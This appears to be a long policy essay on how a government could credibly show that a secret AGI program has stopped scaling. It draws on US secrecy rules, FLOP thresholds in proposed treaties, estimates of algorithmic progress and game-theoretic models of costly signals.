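# How a state could prove that a secret AGI program has stopped scaling

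## Why a secret AI program has trouble proving that it has stopped

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most or all mental work at least as well as people can. Several American companies are openly trying to build one. A government could also try, and could do so in secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. That government might later order a halt, meaning that it stops the activities that make its AI systems more capable, rather than slowing them down or promising to stop later. If it halts because it has lost confidence that it can control the systems, the halt does some good even if nobody else knows about it. But a halt made in response to a rival's threat to attack, or as part of a bargain, works only if outsiders believe it has happened, and they cannot see inside the program.

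No government has acknowledged a secret AGI program, so outsiders can only guess how one would be organized. The state might own the computers and employ the researchers, pay a company to do the work on classified machines, or take a company over. These differences may not matter much to a foreign intelligence service. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, points out that the US government can buy capabilities from independent firms, and that rivals may believe it has close ties to firms when it does not. The paper cites research on Chinese military writers who treated the work of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. If a government halted its own program while its companies carried on, much of such a rival's worry would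 remain.

### What the program would be doing

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train the model, a computer runs it on an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages of training use tasks that software can mark as solved or failed. Inference means running the finished model to calculate outputs while its parameters stay fixed.

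Both jobs consist mostly of multiplication and addition, so engineers measure them in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the computation needed for training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of word fragments in the training data. Inference takes only about 2 × N per fragment, because there are no corrections to work out. Take a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion fragments of training data. Training it needs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. One chip would need about 9,500 years for the job, and 100,000 chips would need five weeks.

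An AGI program therefore needs a data center, a building that holds the chips, the network that lets them work on one model together, and the power supply and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 150 megawatts.

Developers accept these costs because more computation has produced more capable models with unusual regularity. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting text fell roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the error by about 11 percent. Small gains like this took language models from writing rambling paragraphs to writing working software. The pattern may not continue, and better algorithms can achieve the same result with less computation. Still, scaling, or using more computation for training, has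 been the most dependable way to make a system more capable. It also has the largest physical footprint of anything an AGI program does, which makes it an obvious thing to halt and to check.

The same chips can run both training and inference. A program that has stopped training may keep its data center busy with inference work, such as intelligence analysis, so the building will still draw power and give off heat. Satellite images and electricity bills can show that chips are running, but they are much weaker evidence of what the chips are computing.

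### Who is allowed to know

A program's level of secrecy determines who could vouch that it has stopped. The United States is the easiest case to describe because it publishes its secrecy rules. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sorts classified information into Confidential, Secret and Top Secret by the damage a leak would do. To read a file, a person needs both a clearance and a job-related reason, known as the "need to know".

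A special access program has tighter rules than its classification level requires, typically a list of named people, separate briefings and separate secure rooms. The Pentagon may acknowledge such a program or keep its existence secret. Federal law requires the department to report on these programs every year to the defense committees of Congress, and to notify the committees 30 days before it starts a new one. But the Secretary of Defense may waive the normal reporting for a program if he or she judges that reporting would harm national security. For a "waived" program, the secretary informs only the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee, perhaps a dozen people in a Congress of 535. The intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy have similar arrangements under their own rules.

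| Layer | Who may know that the program exists | Who may know what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classified program | Often anyone, for example from a budget line | Cleared staff with a need to know; the committees that oversee the agency |
| Acknowledged special access program | Anyone | People on the access list; the defense committees |
| Unacknowledged special access program | People on the access list; the defense committees | The same people |
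| Waived special access program | People on the access list; the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee | The same people |

When an ordinary classified program halts, a committee can question officials in a closed hearing and then tell the public, in general terms, that it is satisfied. With a waived program, perhaps a dozen legislators would know of the halt, and they could not announce it without revealing that the program had existed. Most of the committee staff, who might think to ask whether a cluster had really switched to inference, would not know about the program. An engineer who confirmed the halt to a newspaper would risk prosecution, just as she would for exposing a program that was still running.

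A program's records can also stay classified long after the program stops. Under the same executive order, records of lasting historical value are normally declassified automatically after 25 years, but agencies can claim exemptions. The records of a program that halted in 2026 could therefore stay classified until 2051 or later.

### A rival and a public

A rival government's main fear is that the halt is a trick to gain time. According to Patell and Guest, this fear arises because sole possession of very powerful AI might give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way against everyone else indefinitely. Adversaries who expected this might attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war, or might develop their own AI more recklessly to keep up. The paper is about promises not to misuse such power rather than promises to stop pursuing it, but one of its objections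 applies to both. An aggressive state could feign restraint until it had the advantage and then break its word.

A rough calculation shows how sure the rival would have to be that the program has stopped. Let p be the probability the rival assigns to the program still running, L the loss it expects if a running program continues, and K the loss it expects from carrying out an attack that would end the program. Attack looks worthwhile when p × L is greater than K, so the evidence for a halt has to bring p below K/L. If K is a tenth of L, the rival must be at least 90 percent sure of the halt, and if K is a hundredth of L, it must be at least 99 percent sure. A government that fears for its survival will set L very high, so evidence that merely makes a halt likely will not satisfy it.

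In practice, a state may need less proof than this calculation suggests. Patell and Guest note that adversaries may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival. Each doubt lowers L, which reduces the amount of proof needed to show a halt. The writers they cite disagree widely about how likely preventive war is.

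A rival that believed the halt could shelve plans for sabotage or a strike. It could also slow its own program, restore safety tests it had dropped in its hurry, or halt as well. But it could instead try to overtake the halting state, so that state has a reason to hesitate before offering too much proof, unless the rival is stopping too.

The public may not know that the program existed. To announce a halt, officials would then have to admit that they had kept the program secret while asking people to believe that it had stopped. The admission would make that claim less credible, because citizens would reasonably wonder what else they had not been told.

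If people believed that the program had stopped, legislators could turn from trying to stop it to making sure that it stayed stopped, and employees with a bad conscience would have less reason to leak. If people didn't believe it, the government could expect inquiries, lawsuits and a search for any remaining parts of the program. Some politicians already want a much wider stop. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Voters from both parties also used that month's midterm elections to show their opposition to unchecked data center construction, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

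The two audiences can also use different evidence. A foreign government has satellites and spies, and it can examine documents in confidence. Citizens depend on courts, journalists and elected representatives, and most citizens can judge only what is public, which every foreign government can also read. Proof that a state gives privately to a rival does not reassure its own voters, who may resent learning, for example, that the Chinese government received answers that Congress did not.

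An announcement alone does little to convince either audience, because a government whose program was still running would have good reason to make the same announcement and could do so just as easily. Economists call this cheap talk. Much of the theory of credible commitment is about how to make statements believable, for example by "tying hands", which means making promises that would be damaging to break.

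### What the public record shows in late 2026

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known official call for a state AGI project. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire an AGI capability. The recommendation is not binding, and Congress is not publicly known to have funded such a program.

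The closest thing in name to a secret AGI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a White House web page, describes it as a science initiative that joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Department of Energy's laboratories. The order provides for training AI models on federal scientific data, so some government-run training is public policy. Building models for scientific research differs from secretly racing to AGI, though both would need similar chips and staff.

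The name of a government AI office is a poor guide to what it does. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, so the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. The office leads the deployment of AI across the department, and its new name marks no technical milestone (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Its redesigned website is more relevant to a halt because it now lists only two officials. Spokespersons also would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control. The similarly named Super Intelligence Force is a separate body. Its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with companies, infrastructure suppliers, consumers, and civic and religious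 groups, according to Interfax-Ukraine's report of Trump's announcement, *Трамп оголосив про створення у США Сил суперінтелекту*.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents on deals that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for uses from logistics to warfighting, and these became the basis of tools now running on classified networks. The documents are evidence that the government uses AI on a large scale, but not that it is training a frontier model. The contracts are also too small to pay for frontier training. At about $30,000 a chip, the chips alone for the cluster in the earlier example would cost $3 billion, 15 times the maximum value of a single contract. The Intercept, the news site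 that published the article, had to sue for the documents, and many of them were heavily redacted.

The public record contains no sign of a secret American program to train frontier models. This is some evidence that none exists, since tens of thousands of chips and the power to run them are hard to hide completely. The evidence is weaker than it would be in a field where work is done openly, because unacknowledged special access programs are designed to stay out of the public record. Anyone trying to confirm that such a program had ended would face the same gap in the record.

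### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed on anything that would let either verify that the other has stopped scaling. The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) welcomed that decision after a two-year gap.

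After the September summit between the United States and China in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what notice each side would owe the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

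War on the Rocks (2026) classed the September measures as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other but include no means of enforcement or verification. Such steps can prevent misunderstandings, but they are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such arrangement, the Vienna Document. Washington could use the new channel to tell Beijing that a program had halted, but Beijing would have no agreed way to test the claim.

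The agreement from the November meeting in Shenzhen was even vaguer. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers to both "any military decisions" and "no major military operation", which are quite different promises. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reported that he did not say what they would be or how they would apply.

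The leaders could put things in writing when they wanted to. *China’s nuclear buildup is ‘hot and heavy,’ Trump says* (Tang, 2026) reported that on the same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". An unwritten understanding depends heavily on the people who reached it, and Trump had just lost ground at home. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quoted the economist Guo Shan, who thought that the Democrats' capture of both chambers of Congress had left Trump less room to deliver on his promises.

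Even a signed and detailed version of the Shenzhen understanding would govern only how armed forces use AI and would not restrict training. A state could keep a human in charge of every military operation while its secret program continued to scale.

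## Stating exactly what has stopped

An AGI program can make its systems more capable in several ways, so a government that says only "we have stopped" has not specified what it stopped. It may have ended its giant training runs while its researchers look for better algorithms, or closed its own laboratory while a contractor continues the work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) divides the inputs to AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, and argues that a lasting halt has to cover all three because advances in one can make up for limits on another. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt and has produced much of the detailed writing on how to define one.

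A vague claim is also hard to test. If a satellite shows one of the program's data centers drawing full power, the government can always say its claim was about some other activity.

### What "stopped" has to cover

A usable statement would contain at least six claims, and they differ a lot in how much an outsider could see.

| Claim | What an outsider could observe | What would still be allowed |
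|---|---|---|
| No large pretraining runs | Tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks; with access to the site, heavy traffic between the chips | Running finished models; small training runs |
| No large post-training runs | Little from outside; new versions of a model that do unexpectedly well on tests | Small corrections to existing models |
| No research into better algorithms | Where known researchers work, and what they publish | Safety testing; research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis |
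| No use of existing models to build successors | Almost nothing from outside; with access, the text going into and out of the models | Translation, intelligence analysis, ordinary software |
| No new chips or data centers | Construction, new power lines, chip purchases | Repairs, and replacements that add no capacity |
| No transfer to contractors or allies | Published contracts; movements of chips and staff | Unrelated contracts |

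Pretraining is the first stage of training, the pass through trillions of words described earlier. It has usually been the largest single block of computation in a model's development, so a promise to stop it is probably the easiest of the six to check. But the promise may barely slow the program. A team that had just finished pretraining its biggest model could make it honestly and spend the next several months on post-training, meaning any later training that changes the model's parameters.

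Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so from outside the work can look like a data center serving ordinary users. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives post-training its own limit, ten times lower than the one for new models. This draft treaty is meant to stop AI development worldwide, but its definitions would also suit a single program. It counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. The paper estimates that 50 to 100 models above its limit for new training already existed in mid-2025. A treaty could not recall the ones that anyone can download, but it could prevent large improvements to them. Likewise,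 a halted program would still have its best model, which more training could improve. The state's claim should also apply the limit to the total of all runs on one model, or the program could split a large run into ten that each stay just under the limit.

Research can continue without large training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Even a cap of eight H100s, which cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, could have allowed half of them. Scher points out that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a team without a big cluster would struggle to confirm its best results. But whether research has stopped depends mostly on what people are doing, so the evidence has to come largely from them. It is also hard to separate the research that should stop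 from the research that should continue. A government that halted because it could not control its systems would want its safety researchers to keep working, and some of what they learn about how models work could help to build better ones.

The fourth claim has become more important as models have improved. The draft treaty would let existing models keep running, because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research by much. A year later, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty took effect. A program could then stop all training and still have its models design the next system, write the code for it and prepare its training data. This work is all inference, which needs relatively little hardware. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000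 chips can run on only a few. The same model might write both payroll software and training code, so this claim has to describe the purpose of the work as well as the machines.

A state might argue that buying new chips is compatible with a halt, because chips do not make a model more capable until somebody trains with them. A rival would have good reason to object that the added chips could sharply cut the program's restart time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If a halted program kept expanding its computing capacity at that rate, after one year it could do a month's training in six days. The exception for replacements should be based on computing capacity rather than the number of chips, because a new chip may be several times as fast as the broken one it replaces.

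The claim about contractors and allies rules out the simplest way to evade the other claims, which is to give the program's best model to a company or an allied government. This can be done without moving any chips. Barnett puts the parameters of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Scher and colleagues would make each government responsible for every organization in its jurisdiction. A government halting only its own program might prefer a claim that covers its agencies and anyone it pays, leaving private AI companies free to continue. That claim would be legitimate, but it would not resolve a rival's worry about the companies.

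### Putting a number on "large"

The first two claims depend on the word "large". Arms-control negotiators have often replaced such words with numbers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. For training, the natural measure is the total number of operations:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds

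Suppose a state has three declared sites, meaning data centers whose existence and role it has disclosed to the other side. Each has 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. At the speed and 40 percent use assumed earlier for the H100, one site in 30 days performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^26 FLOP

That is slightly less than the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP needed for the trillion-parameter model described earlier. Together, the three sites could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the month. The claim should cover their combined total, since developers can spread one training run across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) extends this concern to groups of data centers with only about 5,000 chips each.

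The result depends on technical choices that a careful statement would spell out. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but less precisely. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. Under the assumptions used for the three sites, the same chips would need 18 days. A state could exploit such differences to make a run look smaller, so the draft treaty counts operations in two ways and uses the higher total.

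### Choosing a high limit or a low one

Published proposals set the limit at widely different levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that give figures: the draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2023). The last column below applies each ban to one site from the example.

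| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires monitoring or a license from | Time for one site to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290 days |

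*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a further pair of thresholds. Bilge proposes reserving training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibiting it altogether above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, which is one reason the figures are so far apart. Scher and colleagues therefore set their ban slightly below the scale of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They want a margin in case better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous.

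With a low limit, "stopped" means nearly what it ordinarily does, because almost any serious attempt to build a better general-purpose model would break the promise. But it is hard to prove that nobody has broken it. One site in the example could reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, about 1 percent of a month. To rule out a single forbidden run, the state would have to account for about 99 percent of what the site could have computed that month.

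Small hidden clusters would matter too, because a hundred H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a facility of that size fits in a 12-meter container and has no distinctive cooling equipment, whereas satellites can reliably identify sites with about 10,000. A low limit would also cover harmless work. The draft treaty allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but a suspicious rival could dispute each one.

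A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP makes most of this easier. The hundred hidden chips would need about 800 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 chips would need eight years, so inspectors could focus on very large sites. The state would also give up less, and could keep training useful models of moderate size.

But the program could also go on training very capable models. A single declared site could train at full speed for more than nine months without reaching 10^27, long enough to train the trillion-parameter model eight times. An observer would not call this a halt. The lower licensing threshold in both 10^27 proposals could restrict some of this training, but only if someone outside the program decided what to license. If a government wants others to believe its program has stopped, a limit near 10^24 fits that claim much better, even though it is harder to verify.

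Some proposals also limit how fast a system may calculate. *A Narrow Path* sets a ceiling of 10^19 operations a second, and *Keep the Future Human* sets one of 10^20. One example site performs 10^20 operations a second at its peak. If the stricter ceiling applied to whole data centers, the state would have to split each site into ten or more parts, even if it used the sites only for inference. A speed limit would make any prohibited run take longer, which would give inspectors more time to notice it. At 10^19 operations a second, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years.

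### Why the same limit means less each year

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of size L can do what at the start would have taken

L × g^t

A program could therefore obey a fixed limit and still build better models every year. Scher and colleagues put g at 3, based on historical trends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of roughly 2 to 6, and Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60. The value of g greatly affects how long a promise stays meaningful. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and a model now requires 10^26, which one site could complete in about a month.

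| Computation needed falls each year by a factor of | Time until the model fits under the limit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years |

The estimates vary partly because nobody can measure algorithmic progress directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to infer it. Researchers can compare the computation used to train older and newer models of similar estimated capability, or compare the capability of older and newer models trained with the same amount of computation. Either way, the answer depends on which models they compare and how they score capability. Progress is also uneven. According to a study that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

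A halt might itself slow this process. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains to two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs. If so, much of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms came from growth in computing, and a program held to small runs would gain less than the usual estimates suggest. However, the calculation relies on extrapolation and mainly covers 2017 to 2023. The result is compatible with Barnett's finding about eight-chip research, which counts improvements without weighing how much each one helped. A value of g somewhat below 3 seems plausible for a program that has really stopped scaling, but a rival planning for the worst would not assume this.

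The program also does not control most of the research. Companies and universities would keep publishing better methods, and a halted program could adopt them later without having done any forbidden work itself. Its limit would therefore become less effective even if all its own researchers had stopped working.

A state could deal with this by promising a limit that falls on a fixed schedule. If the limit started at 10^24 FLOP and was divided by three each year, it would be about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. One declared site would exceed that in five minutes, and the size below which a cluster could be ignored would fall at the same rate. Barnett argues that if the trend continued until a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, limits on computation would probably become unworkable.

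The alternative is to revise the figure as evidence comes in. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body lower a limit immediately when waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, approves it. A government that halts on its own has no such body, so it would need to date its statement and explain who will review the limit, how often, and on what evidence.

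## Choosing signals that a program still running would not send

Even a precise statement of the halt is weak evidence, because a government whose program was still running could publish the same six claims and FLOP limit. A rival has good reason to look for stronger evidence.

Cheap talk can still carry some information. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a speaker can convey more through cheap talk when the speaker and listener have more closely aligned interests. Two governments that both feared losing control of their AI systems would have some reason to be frank with each other. Adversaries can convey less this way. The political scientist Robert Trager notes in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2011) that cheap-talk threats sometimes cannot change the other side's beliefs at all.

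Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) models how a statement alone can be credible. A state that hears a hostile statement may respond by arming, finding allies or striking first, so a leader who risks that response probably means what he says. The claim that a program has halted carries no such risk, because it should calm the rival. But announcing a halt also reveals that a secret AGI program existed, which could push the rival to speed up its own. A state that never had a program would have little reason to invite that, so the rival may believe that the program existed but doubt that it has stopped.

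### Four ways to pay for a signal

A costly signal is an act or promise that exposes the sender to a loss, so an observer may learn something about the sender from it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader can tie hands, by making a commitment that brings no loss if kept and a large loss if broken, or sink costs, by taking an immediate loss that no later action will recover.

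In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2021) pointed out that these are only two of four possibilities. The state can take the loss now or later, and how much it loses may or may not depend on its conduct after signaling.

| Type | When the state pays | Does its later conduct change the price? | Example from a halted AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Paying a chip maker's fee for cancelling orders |
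| Installment cost | Later | No | Paying for years to guard and maintain an idle data center |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its promise | Promising voters that training will not resume |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the state recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Depositing money or chips in a third country |

Most real actions mix these types. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Moving chips to a third country would combine three types, because freight is a sunk cost, the host's fees are an installment cost, and the chips are a deposit the host could seize.

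*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies the four types to AI. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test models and votes in international bodies. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities, and its examples of reducible costs include investment in models whose workings people can interpret. None of these has much to do with stopping. The most relevant example is an installment cost: accounting tools that track the use of AI chips in data centers. Those tools would help a state show that its program had halted, but mainly because they could expose a forbidden training run, and much less because they cost money.

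Another example of an installment cost in the brief is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude chatbot until a competitor had released a similar product. This is closer to a halt, since the company gave up something valuable by waiting. But the decision delayed a release and did not stop training, so a company racing ahead in private could have sent the same signal.

Experiments suggest that people respond to costly signals. Quek told 1,707 American adults that one country had threatened war over territory, then varied the type and size of the cost the country bore. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

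| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the types, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. Only the reducible cost raised credibility at both levels. The rows are hard to compare because their scores differ widely even at zero cost, presumably due to the wording. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that sunk costs and tied hands also influenced members of Israel's parliament, so the effect is not confined to people who take online surveys.

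Both studies tested threats. A government announcing a halt is giving an assurance, and there the logic of sunk costs changes.

### Why an expensive gesture can fail

Suppose that being believed when it announces a halt is worth 30 (in arbitrary units) to an honest state, because its rival drops its plans to attack. Being believed is worth 100 to a cheat, a state that announces a halt but secretly keeps training, because it gets the same safety and also gains a lead while the rival relaxes. Suppose also that a state can burn money to show that it is sincere.

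- If the price is below 30, both the honest state and the cheat will pay it, and the rival learns nothing.
- If the price is between 30 and 100, only the cheat will pay. An observer who understood this would treat payment as evidence that the program was still running.
- If the price is above 100, nobody pays.

Any cost high enough to deter the cheat would also deter the honest state. With threats, the honest state has more to gain than the bluffer. A state that would fight for a territory might value it at 100 and a bluffer at 30, so only the first would send a signal that costs 50. This is why sunk costs can work as signals in Fearon's model but fail here.

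Patell and Guest prove a similar result for promises not to exploit a decisive advantage. Let V be what an aggressive state would gain by exploiting the advantage, c the cost of a war to either kind of state, and m the sunk cost. The aggressive state would rather fight than pay m only if m exceeds V + c. But then m also exceeds c, so the restrained state would rather fight too.

Installment costs have the same weakness and perhaps a worse one. Suppose a state signals that its program has halted by paying 3 units a year for ten years to maintain idle buildings under foreign observation. An honest state pays all 30 units, but a cheat that expects a decisive lead in four years pays only 12, because after that it no longer needs anyone to believe it.

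The argument depends on the cheat having more to gain, which may not be true. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or pause, and one of its outcomes is a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser remains safe. A government would gain less by cheating if it expected a safe loss or feared its own systems. For example, if its leaders saw a 20 percent chance that continuing would cause a disaster with a loss of 400, the expected loss of 80 would reduce the gain from cheating from 100 to 20. A sunk cost of 25 would then separate the two, because only the honest state would pay it.

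An expensive gesture is better evidence that a program has stopped when the government stopped it out of fear. But the government would still have to convince its rival that the fear was real, and a government secretly still running its program would have good reason to fake it.

### Giving up the means to continue

The argument also assumes that both kinds of state lose the same amount by sending the signal. That is true of burning money, but a cheating state loses more than an honest one by dismantling a cluster. Both lose the intelligence analysis and other permitted work they would have run on those chips, and the cheating state also loses all the training it had planned.

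Suppose the permitted work on a cluster is worth 20 and the planned training is worth 90. An honest state that dismantles the cluster loses only the permitted work, worth 20, and gains 30 from being believed. A cheating state would lose both the work and the training, worth 110 together, and gain 100 from being believed. Only the honest state is better off dismantling the cluster, even though the cheating state gains more from being believed.

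A hidden site can make this signal unreliable. If a cheating state could move most of its planned training to an undeclared data center, it might lose only 30 in training by dismantling the declared one, or 50 in total, and it would gladly accept that loss. The rival can therefore trust the signal only as far as it is confident that the state has little computing capacity elsewhere.

Other ways of giving up capacity differ in how easily a cheat could imitate them.

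| Action | What a running program would lose | How a cheat could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling chip orders | Future training capacity | Have another agency or a company buy the chips |
| Dismantling a cluster | Current training capacity | Scrap old chips that it was about to replace |
| Moving chips to a third country | Training capacity, if the host can stop forbidden use | Send surplus chips and keep the best |
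| Reassigning the research team | Skills and unwritten knowledge | Rehire the team through a contractor |
| Deleting the best model | The starting point for the next one | Keep a copy |

Deleting the model is the weakest of these signals, because a model is easy to copy and nobody can show that no copy exists. Destroying chips is better because a state can't keep a copy of a chip it has destroyed. Crushing the 100,000 H100s at one of the example sites would destroy $3 billion of hardware that would take time as well as money to replace.

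The age of scrapped chips matters because a government that discards five-year-old hardware may be making room for faster chips. A rival should therefore ask what share of its total capacity the program has lost, and whether the government has also cancelled orders for new chips. Quek's results also suggest that token gestures do little. A state that dismantled one small cluster out of ten might seem unwilling to dismantle the rest.

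An honest state might prefer to sell the chips, since that would recover some of their value. But the buyer could rent them back to the state, or a rival could worry that it would. Crushing the chips is more convincing, although it wastes more of their value.

Such signals are harder for a secret program to send than for a company. The rival has to know that the cluster existed, that it belonged to the program, and roughly how much capacity remains. Cancelling an order placed through a front company means little to a rival that never knew of the order, and explaining it would reveal how the program buys its chips. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that costly signals involve tensions between transparency and security, and that governments must choose how and through which channels to reveal a capability. A private demonstration to the rival might protect more secrets than a public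 one.

### A penalty that falls mainly on cheats

A state that doesn't want to destroy its chips can instead accept a penalty that it would pay only if someone found a violation. Let L be the size of the penalty, p the chance of catching a cheat, and q the chance that a false alarm leads to the same finding against an honest state. The cheat expects to lose p × L and the honest state q × L. The penalty has to satisfy two conditions:

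p × L ≥ 100, so that cheating does not pay

q × L ≤ 30, so that an honest state will accept the risk

The penalty must therefore lie between 100/p and 30/q, which is possible only if p is at least 100/30 (about 3.3) times q.

| Chance of catching a cheat (p) | Chance of a false alarm (q) | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty an honest state accepts | Can it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
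| 50% | 5% | 200 | 600 | Yes |
| 20% | 5% | 500 | 600 | Barely |
| 10% | 5% | 1,000 | 600 | No |
| 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 3,000 | Yes |

The last row is encouraging for a halting state because it shows that even a one-in-ten chance of being caught is enough if false alarms are rare and the penalty is huge. In practice, p depends mostly on whether intelligence services could find a hidden data center.

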